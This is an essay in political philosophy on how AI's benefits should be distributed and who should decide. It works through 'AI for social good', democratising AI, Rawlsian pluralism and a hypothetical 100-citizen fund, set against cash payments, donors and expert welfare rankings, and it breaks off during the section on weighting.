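# Deciding Together What AI Should Be Good For: Collective Institutions and the Distribution of AI's Benefits

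## What "AI for social good" leaves undecided

"AI for social good" is a label that companies, universities, charities and United Nations agencies put on AI projects meant to help society, from medical diagnosis to software that spots poachers in wildlife photographs. The label took hold in the 2010s. A summer programme named Data Science for Social Good started in 2013, and the UN's telecommunications agency held its first summit on AI for good in 2017. In *AI for the Common Good?!*, Berendt (2018) found that the people such initiatives intend to help are generally not the people who pay. Sellers of ordinary products learn that customers dislike them when sales fall, but a "for good" project has no market price to show what it is worth, so its claim to be good needs other evidence.

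Social good here means benefit to society as a whole, and people dispute what that consists of. They can use the label without saying which goods they mean, who should receive them or who gets to choose. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Envisioning Communities* that researchers had seldom proposed definitions and had never agreed on one. They cite Ben Green's criticism that the label is loose enough to cover both police reform and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime. In the best-known attempt at a definition, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues include AI that reduces problems for human life or the natural world, or that enables "socially preferable" developments. A police chief and a campaigner against the police could both accept this definition and still disagree about which developments are socially preferable.

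Ethics codes have the same gap. Berendt quotes the Asilomar Principles, a list of aims for AI, under which the technology should benefit "as many people as possible" and superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". Both phrases are compatible with many ways of dividing the benefits, and neither includes a method for settling conflicts between ideals.

The word "social" is also ambiguous, because whether a system does society good can depend on which members of society one looks at. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet's *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?* uses automated welfare as its example. Governments present software that checks identities, calculates payments and flags fraud as an improvement for everyone. But a claimant whose payments the system wrongly suspends must fight a bureaucracy in which no caseworker has met them. In India, a man starved to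 death because of a technical problem with the identity card that entitled him to food aid. The people who most need welfare are also the least able to refuse the software.

### Four things people call democratising AI

Companies also promise to "democratise" AI, but this promise is no more definite. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that people use the word for four different aims.

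- Democratising use means making AI tools easy for many people to get and operate. Microsoft had this in mind when it set out to put AI into every application.
- Democratising development means letting more people help to build the systems. The company Hugging Face, with French government money, coordinated over 1,000 volunteers who built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
- Democratising profits means spreading the wealth that AI firms earn, whether through taxes, donations or payments to the people whose writing and art went into the training data.
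- Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects a share in the decisions: who may use a system, who may build on it, and where the profits go.

The first three are forms of access, which a single owner can grant without consulting anyone. In 2022, Stability AI itself decided to let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued against leaving such a powerful technology to "a centralised, unelected entity". Seger and colleagues point out that he was defending open release as a way to disperse control, and did not address who should make such an important decision.

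Google Research published a technique for cloning styles in generated art but withheld the code for fear that people would use it to make misleading images. Eleven days later, a programmer had reproduced the technique on top of Stable Diffusion, and then released the result publicly. The people whom the images might mislead had no part in Google's decision to withhold the code or the programmer's decision to release a working version.

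Profits can likewise benefit many people while only a few decide how to spend them. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg pledged 99% of his Facebook shares to charitable causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Common Good* relates this pledge to an old disagreement about private wealth. Aristotle wanted citizens to own wealth privately and contribute it to common needs, and on his view the pledge reflects well on a society. Many others think something has gone wrong when one person controls a fortune of over $45 billion, however generously that person spends it. The recipients may get excellent schools without having any say in whether the money should go to schools.

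Conversely, people may decide together that access should be narrow. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs that someone could also use to discover poisons. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having it. A public that weighed this might license a handful of researchers to use the tool and require that the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them. Use of the tool would then be restricted, but its benefits would be widely shared and the decision would be democratic.

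Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over the other three aims, because wider access is valuable only to the extent that it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. That seems slightly too strong. A patient who gets sound medical advice from a free chatbot is better off even if the public had no say in how it is governed. The argument is stronger when the aims conflict. Open release helps outside developers but also helps people who want to do harm, and supporting wider access doesn't settle how much risk of harm is worth accepting to help those developers.

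Divya Siddarth, one of the co-authors, later replaced "profits" with "benefits" in the list, in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*. The change is useful because money is only one of the things AI yields that people can share. Services are another, such as cheap medical advice or an app that answers a blind person's questions about their surroundings. A third is the direction of research and deployment, meaning which problems developers work on. Siddarth argues that technology funding pushes development towards fast-growing start-ups with few physical assets, and that companies may not pursue uses with broad public benefit unless the state pays for them.

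The third kind of benefit differs from the first in its timing. A government can tax firms' profits and distribute the revenue after the firms have earned them. By then, developers have already chosen what to build, and money is little help to people who need a tool that nobody made.

### One hundred citizens and $100 million

A hypothetical country of 100 citizens has a benefits fund of $100 million, which is money derived from AI that the public can spend. Sixty citizens want to spend it on health projects, twenty-five on retraining workers whom AI has displaced, and fifteen on AI tools in a minority language that existing systems handle badly. Together, the three groups' proposals cost far more than the fund holds.

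All three groups have a decent case. The sixty can point out that anyone may fall ill, so health spending protects every citizen. The twenty-five can reply that the gains that filled the fund came from changes that put people out of work, and that those workers therefore have a prior claim. The fifteen can say that companies already sell health software and training courses but see no profit in a small language, so only public money will ever fund that work. They might add that as more services run on AI, people who cannot use it in their own language will lose access to those services.

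"Spend it for the social good" rules out none of these. The other slogans are little better. The profits are already in public hands, and every citizen could have free access to whatever the fund pays for, but that doesn't settle how to spend the money. Even "benefit as many people as possible" could mean a small improvement for all 100 people or a large one for the few who lost their livelihoods.

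Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether retraining leads to jobs and how many illnesses the health projects would prevent. Good evidence would change some minds. But even if the citizens agreed on exactly what each million dollars would do, they could still disagree about whether a year of healthy life matters more than rebuilding someone's working life or keeping a language alive for another generation.

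### Why informed and decent people differ

They disagree at that point because they hold different conceptions of the good, a term popularized by the political philosopher John Rawls. *Justice As Fairness* (Rawls, 1985) describes a conception of the good as a more or less definite scheme of final ends, the things a person wants for their own sake. It also includes attachments to other people, loyalties to groups, and a religious, philosophical or moral outlook that gives those ends and attachments their meaning. Applied to AI, a conception of the good is a person's or group's view of what makes lives and societies go well, and therefore of what the technology should be used for.

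This is much broader than self-interest. One of the fifteen may speak the majority language perfectly and expect to gain nothing from the new tools, but still want them so that his grandmother's language outlives her. A healthy young woman among the sixty may want clinics for strangers.

Rawls held that a free society will always contain many conflicting conceptions of the good, even if nobody in it is foolish or wicked. He called this reasonable pluralism and explained it by what he called the burdens of judgment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls* describes. The deepest questions of religion, philosophy and morality are very hard, and conscientious people answer them differently because their upbringing, class, occupation and other experiences differ. A nurse who has watched patients deteriorate on a waiting list and a clerk whose whole office closed have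 each learned something true about what matters that the other has not. Talking may bring them closer, but Rawls thought that only the oppressive use of state power could unite a whole society around one conception of the good, and his example was the Inquisition.

The word "reasonable" limits what the phrase covers. Reasonable citizens, in Rawls's sense, propose terms that others can accept and keep to them if others do. They will not force their own doctrine on other reasonable people, even when they have a majority. If one of the sixty opposes the language tools because he despises the people who speak the language, he is not reasonable in this sense, and the idea does not require the others to treat his view as one more respectable opinion.

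The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Reason* reports that nearly everyone working in this tradition accepts that deep disagreement has sources besides irrationality, prejudice and self-interest, although Rawls's own account of those sources has been extensively criticized. Rawls was also asking a larger question than how to divide a budget. He wanted to know how one constitution could rightly bind Catholics, Muslims and atheists, and he allowed citizens to vote on much ordinary legislation according to their fuller convictions. Reasonable pluralism explains why the 100 citizens will probably still disagree after an honest discussion, but it does not follow that they have to settle the matter by a vote, or even together.

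### Known in advance, or settled by a procedure

Political philosophers have an older name for what such a fund should serve, the common good, and they disagree about whether anyone can know what it is before citizens decide. Those who hold a substantive account think we can, because certain goods or values benefit everyone and good government consists in providing them. On a procedural account, the common good is whatever citizens decide together through a fair procedure, and nobody needs to know it beforehand.

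Someone with a substantive account could in principle divide the $100 million alone. A utilitarian would estimate how much wellbeing each project adds and fund the projects that add the most in total. An admirer of Rawls might stretch his difference principle to cover a single budget. The principle permits inequalities only where they most benefit the least advantaged, so this person would look for the worst-off group, which might be the displaced workers or the speakers of the minority language.

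Views also differ on how to treat the interests of groups. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a communal conception, citizens set aside what they want as members of a trade or region and attend to the interests they share as citizens, which probably favours health. Under a distributive conception, they start from the groups' competing claims and use some principle to divide resources among the groups.

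So different people at the desk would reach different answers, and choosing between the accounts reopens the original dispute at a more abstract level. Official lists of goals have the same problem. The AI for Good summit took its aims from the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger and improving health. It matters that governments agreed on that list, but an official with a limited budget would still have to rank the goals.

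There is also a historical reason for suspicion. Berendt argues that even a value said to need no justification has to be declared such by someone, and that the authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century all claimed to act for a common good. Jaede, in *The Concept of the Common Good*, cites the Nazi maxim that placed the general good before personal welfare. He also cites Marx and Engels, who charged that every ruling class presents its own interest as the interest of all. Their suspicion applies reasonably well to an AI company that announces what will benefit humanity, though such a company is in a very different position from a dictatorship.

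On a procedural account, the 100 citizens would hear the evidence, give one another reasons and decide by a rule they regard as fair. This gives the result legitimacy, so even those who disagree have a reason to accept it. Seger and colleagues describe legitimacy as acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, which people can grant while still thinking the decision was a mistake.

A group can follow its rules faithfully and still do something dreadful. If 99 citizens voted to bar the hundredth from every clinic, a pure proceduralist would struggle to explain why that was wrong. Most defenders of procedures therefore build some substantive moral requirements into them. The philosopher Joshua Cohen requires citizens to offer reasons that others could accept as equals, which rules out arguments that assume some people's interests count for less. Berendt mentions constitutional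 clauses that no majority may abolish, which serve a similar purpose.

Other democrats, in a tradition that goes back to Rousseau, judge laws by a standard independent of the procedure that produced them. They hold that laws should serve common interests and that democratic decision is the most reliable way to find laws that do. On this view, citizens can follow the right procedure and still reach the wrong answer, which is impossible on a purely procedural view.

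Bondi and colleagues propose a test for AI projects that combines a fixed requirement with community choice. It draws on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge a society by what its members are actually able to do and be. A project counts as social good only if it takes concrete steps towards giving every member of the affected community the freedom to live in ways they have reason to value. The community works out which freedoms those are. Applied to the fund, the test would rule out a plan that raised total welfare by sacrificing a few citizens' freedoms, and it would let the citizens choose among the remaining plans.

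It also requires somebody to say who belongs to the community. That is easy with exactly 100 citizens, but an AI system can affect people in many countries who share no government. Berendt found that "for good" initiatives tend to give less attention to the boundaries of the society they mean to serve than to other questions.

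## The argument for deciding collectively, and its critics

The 100 citizens need some way of choosing between clinics, retraining and language tools. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, an essay aimed at the technology industry, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues argue that people should make such choices collectively. They open with the Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s science kit that contained real uranium and that parents could buy for their children. Rules now prevent this, and few people miss the wider access. Acosta-Navas and colleagues suggest that wider access to powerful AI models may also do harm. They also argue that even if a company plans to spread AI's benefits and not just the tools, somebody still has to decide what counts as good, who receives it and by what means, because "social good" is always underspecified. They want these decisions made through a collective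 process that can "weigh, sort and prioritize" people's different ideas.

Their reasoning fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. "Social good" is underspecified.
2. Distributing AI's benefits therefore means choosing among rival versions of the social good.
3. Such choices are matters of public concern.
4. Matters of public concern call for a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding collectively.
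5. Therefore, distributing AI's benefits calls for such a procedure.

The authors defend the claim that "social good" is underspecified mainly by asking questions that companies have left open. They treat the need to choose as an obvious consequence and assume that the choice is a public matter. They describe a fair, free and equal procedure as the central idea of democracy, and briefly give two reasons for wanting one. The first is that democratic governance has value in itself. The second is that it is "particularly good at avoiding very bad outcomes", though they give no evidence about outcomes.

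Vagueness alone would not justify a collective decision. "A good holiday" is just as vague, but families can take different holidays without agreeing on what the phrase means. The citizens, however, have only one fund. A million dollars spent on clinics can't be spent on language tools, and the fifteen people who wanted the tools have to live with the result. It is therefore easy to accept that spending public money is a public concern, but harder to accept the same about a private company's decision to spend its own money on a coding assistant instead of a translation tool. The company's choice may affect millions of people, but so does a car maker's, and most democracies let car makers choose their own models within the law.

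Parts of the argument are much older than the essay. In *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held compared several definitions of the public interest and concluded that people can use the term meaningfully only if they have a political system for deciding between rival claims.

Ben Green similarly argued in *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) that data scientists are political actors, because their work affects people's rights, status and resources. In a talk, *“Good” isn’t good enough*, Green urged computer scientists who want to do good to examine their political commitments and to stop ranking technical considerations above other kinds of knowledge. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact AI for Good* (2026), the researcher Abeba Birhane criticises industry and international organisations for treating complex political issues technocratically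 under the "AI for good" label.

Green's remedy differs from the essay's. He wants the field to adopt a politics of social justice and work with communities as partners in movements for it. A data scientist who followed his advice might join the displaced workers' campaign for retraining. Acosta-Navas and colleagues want a procedure that would also be fair to the people campaigning for clinics.

### Why the people affected should have a say

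The essay moves quickly from disagreement about the good to a collective procedure. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) supplies a step in between. It concerns who should set the rules for AI systems' behaviour, but its reasoning also applies to AI's benefits. An official can't justify imposing one way of dividing the fund by showing that it is right, because reasonable people disagree about which way is right, whether there is a single right answer, and how anyone could find it. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. Advocates of democracy hope to fill it with the political justification that everyone affected by the decision had a say in it.

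A lottery between the three plans would also avoid any pretence of knowing the answer, so democrats need a positive reason for giving people a say.

One reason for deciding collectively is equal standing. An official who overrules the nurse and the clerk ranks her own judgement above theirs without being able to show that it is better. A lottery would treat the two equally but ignore their views. Giving them an equal say takes account of their views and ranks neither person above the other.

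In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that a procedure should embody good relations between people, whatever else it achieves. They cite psychological research going back to the 1970s, which found that people are more satisfied with a result when they think the process was fair, even if the result goes against them. Two features that researchers call voice and benevolence matter especially. Voice means having a chance to be heard, and benevolence means that the decision-makers are willing to consider a person's needs and make this clear.

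Wielinga and Buijsman describe an experiment in which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used an algorithm to divide goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules to participants did not make the results seem fairer to them. Participants did rate the process as fairer when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Yet 80% of the groups left the division as it was. Perhaps people valued having the chance to change it. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participants may instead have discovered, by experimenting, that the algorithm's division was already the best available.

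It would not be enough for people to feel that a process is fair, because a skilful company could make its customers feel heard and then do what it had always planned.

Wielinga and Buijsman's other argument, which does not depend on feelings, comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. She defined domination as a condition in which some people can determine what others do, or the conditions under which they do it, while the others have no comparable power in return. Dutch civil servants, for example, have often developed algorithms for local government without a policy decision by elected politicians. Residents have to live with the results but had no part in the choice. On this view, a wise official who gave the 100 citizens exactly the division they would have voted for would still dominate them, because they could not have made her do otherwise.

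Freedom from domination is also the central concern of modern republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that draws on Aristotle and Rousseau and includes Philip Pettit. Republicans hold that government should promote the common good, and that citizens stay free under its laws only if they can contest and change them. As with the UN's goals, people can agree on a general list of common goods but dispute what they require in practice and how far into the future they extend.

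On the republican view, AI governance has a democratic deficit between general principles and detailed rules. Companies and officials endorse fairness or the benefit of humanity, then write laws and configure products with little public argument. In December 2023, a small group of negotiators settled crucial parts of the EU's AI Act, and ordinary citizens could not take part. A critic could deny that this was a deficit, since the negotiators represented elected governments and an elected parliament. Republicans also expect citizens to help produce the common good as well as receive it, which in the language group's case might mean recording speech or testing tools. That ideal is attractive, but it would be hard for someone with two jobs to meet.

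The remaining reason for giving people a say is that it leads to better results. One version of this argument is that people know their own interests best. Steingrüber and Baum find this plausible where experts' biases would disadvantage some group, but they note that supporters of democracy also have to explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

Another version relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose voters face two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing it. If *p* is greater than one half, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

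Real voters are rarely independent, since many follow the same news and repeat the same mistakes. Mathematicians have weakened the theorem's assumptions, but Steingrüber and Baum point out that democrats would still have to show that the weaker ones hold. A panel of experts could also vote and claim the same advantage. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is awkward for those who favour democracy because there may be no correct answer. It could help the citizens with factual disagreements, but it is hard to see how it could help them rank a language against a year of healthy life.

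The essay's claim about avoiding very bad outcomes is more modest and probably easier to defend. People who disagree about the best use of a fund can still agree that losing all of it to fraud would be a disaster. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how democracies guard against such errors by having opponents compete for office and letting citizens challenge decisions through courts and ombudsmen. The threat of a challenge gives people in power a reason to respond before things go badly wrong. However, an assembly that meets for a few weekends and then dissolves would not provide these protections, because they come from elections and courts that last for years.

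Wielinga and Buijsman prefer relational reasons for democracy to reasons based on its results, because anyone who values democracy only for its results should abandon it as soon as something else works better. They are right that relying on results alone makes the case for democracy fragile. But they also accept that fair treatment will sometimes conflict with the best outcome, and say only that fairness can sometimes take priority. If a fair procedure chose clinics that saved fewer lives than an expert's plan would, citizens could not use Wielinga and Buijsman's account to decide how many lost lives would be too many.

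### Objections to wider participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that it rests on weak grounds, duplicates existing institutions, uses too many resources, is morally short-sighted and is the wrong response to injustice. He would instead strengthen democratic control by making public administration and the executive more democratic.

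He calls the grounds weak because AI does not itself give people a reason to demand democratic control. They have such a reason when something coerces them, has a pervasive impact on their lives or involves them in a scheme of social cooperation, and states do all three. But when software stops a claimant's welfare payments, the power to stop them belongs to the welfare agency, which already had it when clerks worked on paper. The agency therefore needs democratic authority, but its software does not need a separate mandate.

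Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts increasingly depend on it and people in modern societies cannot opt out. This stretches the word a long way, since nobody can easily opt out of electricity either, and few people would call that coercion. Wielinga and Buijsman have a better reply, which accepts Himmelreich's own test. Social networks and search engines have a pervasive impact, and they could not exist in their present form without their algorithms, so their impact cannot be attributed to an earlier, paper-based institution.

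A public benefits fund easily passes Himmelreich's test, since spending common money is plainly a scheme of social cooperation. The test is harder to pass for proposals to let the public decide which products a private company develops.

The objection that participation takes time and money is partly about fairness, because the people whom AI treats worst tend to have the least of both. Better-off volunteers will decide on their behalf if they stay away, but if they attend, they may end up working for someone else's benefit. Wielinga and Buijsman compare this to universities expecting their Black staff to do extra diversity work that benefits the university more than the staff.

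Organisers can reduce the problem by paying participants or, as Maas and Moreno Inglés recommend, by involving a representative group instead of everyone. If each citizen spent 20 hours on the fund, all 100 would spend 2,000 hours in total. A panel of twelve would spend 240, which seems reasonable for a decision about $100 million but not for each of the hundreds of small choices that go into a piece of software. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore suggest concentrating on governance, where participants gain control, and asking less of them in design, where they mostly supply labour. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* comes closer to Himmelreich's position. It endorses democratic legitimacy but favours indirect oversight because wide participation would burden citizens.

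Himmelreich also argues that participation is morally myopic, and that it creates popular oversights and moral problems of its own. This might happen with the fund. The sixty citizens who want health projects have all been ill or know someone who has. Most of them have never tried to use a public service in a language that its software handles badly, so they may not notice the harm this does. Cohen and Suzor illustrate the general point with a similar example, in which everyone has an interest in being able to speak their own language, but a majority may fail to recognise a threat to that interest when only a minority experiences it.

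This is a good objection to only counting votes. Wielinga and Buijsman share it, and want disadvantaged groups to have guaranteed representation and decision-makers to give their views due weight. Cohen and Suzor would add ways for outsiders to organise and challenge a decision, since even a carefully run discussion can exclude people or avoid awkward subjects. Participants may still miss something important with either remedy, but an official deciding alone also has blind spots and has fewer people to point them out.

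The last of these objections concerns injustice. People often call for democratic AI after learning of a biased system, such as hiring software that discriminates. Himmelreich replies that democracy would not necessarily cure the bias, since voters can be prejudiced too. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, explains that Himmelreich mainly means competitive elections and vote counting. These procedures give people formal equality but take no moral position, so majority rule could make an unjust system harder to remove. Lin, who also co-wrote the essay with Acosta-Navas, sees more promise in small, randomly selected groups that study and discuss an issue. She cites research suggesting that such groups can reduce power imbalances and help their members overcome biases.

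Himmelreich is right about clear injustices. If software denies people jobs because of their race, they need a court or regulator to stop it, and they should not have to win a vote first. But the argument about benefits starts from a case in which the sixty, the twenty-five and the fifteen all have reasonable claims, and no court could find that two of the groups were simply wrong.

A more general worry is that democracies decide badly. Voters can be misinformed, ignore scientists or change their minds abruptly, and their governments are often slow. Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, accepts all of this but thinks that control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse. She would repair democratic institutions, including the newsrooms and activist groups that help the public understand and challenge official accounts. Some people consider democratic control impossible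 because a few firms already dominate AI, but she replies that such fatalism is self-fulfilling. In a later paper, *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues identify eight sceptical arguments that they regard as misconceptions, though they allow that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

Zimmermann's comparison is persuasive about who should have the final say. A board answers to its owners, and the public cannot vote it out. But it does not follow that a board would make every decision worse, and she offers no evidence that it would. Her remedy is largely to strengthen existing institutions, which a defender of parliaments could accept.

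### What elected legislatures leave undone

Himmelreich's charge of redundancy deserves the most attention, because it could be correct even if all the essay's premises are true. Suppose the 100 citizens already elect a parliament. Every year its members decide how much to spend on hospitals, job centres and minority-language schools, so they weigh health against work and culture, as the fund requires. Parties campaign on different priorities, committees hear evidence, and voters can remove members whose choices they dislike. Money from AI is no different from other money. If the citizens set up an assembly chosen by lottery beside the parliament, two bodies will claim to speak for them, and voters will be unable to remove the assembly's members.

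Himmelreich also distinguishes between coarse-grained decisions, such as setting performance standards, and fine-grained ones, such as choosing the data on which to train a model. Democratic institutions should control the standards, and developed countries already have institutions for that. Experts, developers and entrepreneurs can handle the details, where the benefits of a democratic process would not justify the burden.

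Wielinga and Buijsman reply that legislation leaves too much open. If a law permits generative AI only when its output carries a watermark, a company could comply and still replace its translators with the software, even though nobody had decided democratically that it may. They are right that a democratic law about AI does not make every use it permits democratic. But a parliament that is worried about translators can pass another law. If it debates the matter and leaves the choice to employers, that is arguably a collective decision too.

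Fine-grained decisions are a harder case for Himmelreich. A parliament might require electric cars in each neighbourhood to share limited charging capacity fairly, leaving a developer to turn "fairly" into a schedule. A schedule that uses the power as efficiently as possible could mean that a nurse on night shifts has an empty battery when she needs to leave. One that lets drivers pay extra for a convenient time favours people with money. The developer's choice between them is political, though it looks technical. The same could happen with the fund if parliament voted $60 million for "health" and an official's scoring formula determined whether hospices or fertility clinics received it.

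Still, this is a reason to make administration more democratic, as Himmelreich himself proposes. The official could publish her formula, invite objections and defend it before a parliamentary committee. If the formula were especially controversial, a small panel of citizens might help to write it, which would be a new form of participation within the existing system.

Lin also objects to relying on legislatures because AI changes quickly and lawmakers often lack the expertise to regulate it. That is true, but randomly selected citizens usually know even less and need time to learn, so it is a better argument for well-staffed agencies than for assemblies. Her concern about capture is a stronger objection to Himmelreich's position. She cites research indicating that US policy favours industry and people with the highest incomes over the working and middle classes. If legislators depend on wealthy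 donors, the sixty and the fifteen may both lose to a company that wants the fund to buy its products. Members of a randomly selected panel have no campaigns to finance, which removes one route of influence, but their recommendations will achieve little if the same legislators are free to ignore them.

Elections also give legislators only a rough idea of what people want. A citizen might vote for a party for its tax policy but disagree with its plans for the fund, and she cannot show this on the ballot. The fifteen may be too scattered to elect anyone. A separate discussion of the fund would give parliament information that a general election does not. Parliament could get some of it from surveys and hearings, though, so the case for anything more elaborate depends on how much better the information would be.

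In other cases a legislature could act, but the public never learns there is a decision to make. Zimmermann describes how several German states adopted police software from the American company Palantir under inconspicuous names, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria. She wants journalists to expose such deals and the public to have a say before officials sign them. San Francisco's Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance is roughly this kind of law. It barred the police from using facial recognition and required meaningful public input before officials acquire or use surveillance technology. The city's elected supervisors passed it as ordinary legislation, and Lin reports that other scholars have cited it as a model of bottom-up democracy.

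The weaker form of the argument for deciding collectively survives these objections. When people cannot share a benefit without ranking competing goods, and the ranking will bind all of them, a collective authority in which they have equal standing should decide. An elected legislature can be that authority. Acosta-Navas and colleagues ask for lasting democratic structures, and a parliament fits that description at least as well as a citizens' assembly.

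The stronger claim, that the public needs new participatory bodies, also requires that existing institutions are handling the decision badly and that a new body is likely to improve on them enough to justify its cost. Both are questions of evidence, and the answers will vary. In a country with a responsive parliament and one modest fund, a new assembly would probably add little. The case for one is much stronger where legislators depend on the companies they are supposed to regulate, or where a minority like the fifteen keeps losing without a hearing. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against any company monopolising AI.

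Even the weaker claim depends on the premise that distributing benefits means choosing among versions of the social good. If the fund paid each of the 100 citizens $1 million, they could spend it on clinics, courses or language tools without first agreeing on which mattered most.

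## Sharing benefits without agreeing on the good

With $1 million each, the fifteen could pool their money to build the language tools, which a majority would probably never vote to give them. Handing out cash is one of several ways to share AI's benefits that seem to avoid a collective decision about what is good. Others leave the decision to donors, experts or AI systems.

### Equal cash payments

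The philosophical case for cash developed partly in response to a footnote in which Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public funds. Philippe Van Parijs replied in 1991 that a liberal society should feed them. *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) explains that he thought justice required giving everyone the means to pursue their own conception of the good, even if that meant surfing instead of working. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) sets out his standard, which he called real freedom. Under this standard, the person with the fewest opportunities should have at least as many as the person with the fewest would have under any other feasible arrangement.

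An official who hands out equal cheques doesn't have to compare a year of healthy life with the survival of a language, but she does have to know who gets a cheque. *Should surfers be ostracized?* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes the view that it is illiberal to make people work for resources that resemble gifts. A citizen who thinks everybody should contribute before they collect will not find unconditional payments neutral. One Project's *How to Make AI* argues that the public is owed a share of AI's gains because companies built the technology on millennia of writing, art and science. It proposes that residents decide together how to spend that share, so even people who regard the money as a common inheritance may not want to pay it out to individuals.

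The amount to distribute is easy to set when a fund holds exactly $100 million. If the money comes from a continuing share of AI companies' income, someone must choose the share and decide whether to pay the money out now or invest it for later. Whoever sets the payment schedule also affects which plans people can carry out. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, is running a trial in western Kenya in which some communities received one or two years' income at once, others received the same amount in monthly payments over three years, and a third group is receiving small monthly payments for twelve years. In *Why UBI won't save us from AI*, an October 2025 panel discussion, the charity's chief executive, Nick Allardice, said that people who received a lump sum had so far done better on basically every indicator than those paid over three years, because they invested the money.

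Saffron Huang of the AI company Anthropic worried on the same panel that payments could shrink. If AI did most of the work, governments would no longer depend on ordinary people's taxes, and people who lived on the payments would have little leverage. She would rather spread ownership, skills and capital beforehand. Caitlin Tulloch, GiveDirectly's research director, pointed out that deliberative bodies are slow, which makes it harder for anyone to cut off payments suddenly. Tulloch favours cash, but she also sees a use for collective institutions in protecting it.

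The panellists also disagreed about whose needs come first. Allardice cared most about the 800 million people in extreme poverty, and he thought lifting them out of it would cost less than $300 billion. Huang had spent more time on office workers in rich countries, whose jobs she considered most exposed to AI. Equal payments within one country would not reach most of the people in extreme poverty.

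Cash is also a poor way to buy things that protect everyone at once. Suppose a system for detecting disease outbreaks would cost $5 million and be worth $100,000 to each citizen, or $10 million in all. If each citizen paid $50,000, everyone would benefit. But the system would also protect people who hadn't paid, so each citizen does best by keeping the $50,000 and hoping that the other 99 contribute. If enough of them reason this way, nobody builds it. A tax would solve the problem, but citizens would have to decide on it collectively.

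Sharing knowledge raises the same difficulty. *AI Benefits Post 4*, from a series on distributing AI's benefits that Cullen O'Keefe wrote while working at OpenAI, gives the example of a vaccine, whose formula any number of people can use at little further cost once somebody has worked it out. He therefore thinks a company with a small amount to give should usually fund such goods, and consider dividing money among countries by population only when the amount is very large. But the formula is worth little to people who would never have caught the disease, so choosing which vaccine to develop means choosing whom to help. Tulloch reads the evidence as showing that cash works best where there are already schools and roads, which recipients can't easily buy for themselves.

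### Leaving the choice to donors and companies

Private donors can fund clinics, courses and language tools without asking the public to rank them. If enough donors have different interests, each of the three groups may find a donor. Donors can also try things that a majority would consider a waste of money. O'Keefe recommends that large benefactors fund a portfolio of projects, partly because nobody yet knows which will do the most good and partly because people's circumstances differ so much.

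But people with no money to give have no say in the portfolio. In *Lorenzo Buonanno's Shortform*, a page on an online forum, grant-makers report that Good Ventures, a large foundation, is now open to considering more projects in right-of-centre AI policy, case by case. They also say they increasingly work with other donors and expect to find money for promising projects that don't suit Good Ventures. That is reassuring if the donors' interests vary. If every donor spoke the majority language, the fifteen might get nothing and would have nobody to appeal to.

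Companies also tend to neglect causes that earn no return, so Siddarth wants states to pay for AI models in areas such as health, education and financial literacy.

If the citizens handed their own $100 million to a foundation, they would be making a collective decision, and a rather important one.

### Experts who rank projects by welfare

O'Keefe expected most companies that give away AI's benefits to lack the expertise to do it well. In his series *AI Benefits* (2021), he suggested that they rely on a body of specialists called a Benefits Group. The group could be inside or outside the company, and its powers could range from giving advice to controlling the whole process. He thought an external group would probably be less inclined to put the company's interests before society's.

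Experts could settle some of the citizens' factual disputes, but they would still have to turn the facts into a ranking. In *AI Benefits Post 2*, O'Keefe's main goal is to maximise wellbeing, but he also thinks benefits plans should distribute fairly, respect recipients' autonomy, allow for democratic decisions and avoid overconfident predictions about complex systems. He admits that he has not come close to working out how to pursue several objectives at once.

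The choice between the plans can depend on the weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose experts measure wellbeing in points and find that the health plan would give each of the 100 citizens 6 points, for a total of 600. The retraining plan would give 20 points to each of the 25 displaced workers and nothing to anyone else, for a total of 500. The health plan scores higher if all points count equally. But the experts might think that gains matter more when they go to people who have lost their livelihoods. If they multiply those workers' points by 1.5, retraining scores 750 and health scores 675. Retraining scores higher at any weight above about 1.29, and no clinical trial or labour market study can establish whether the right weight is 1.2 or 1.4.

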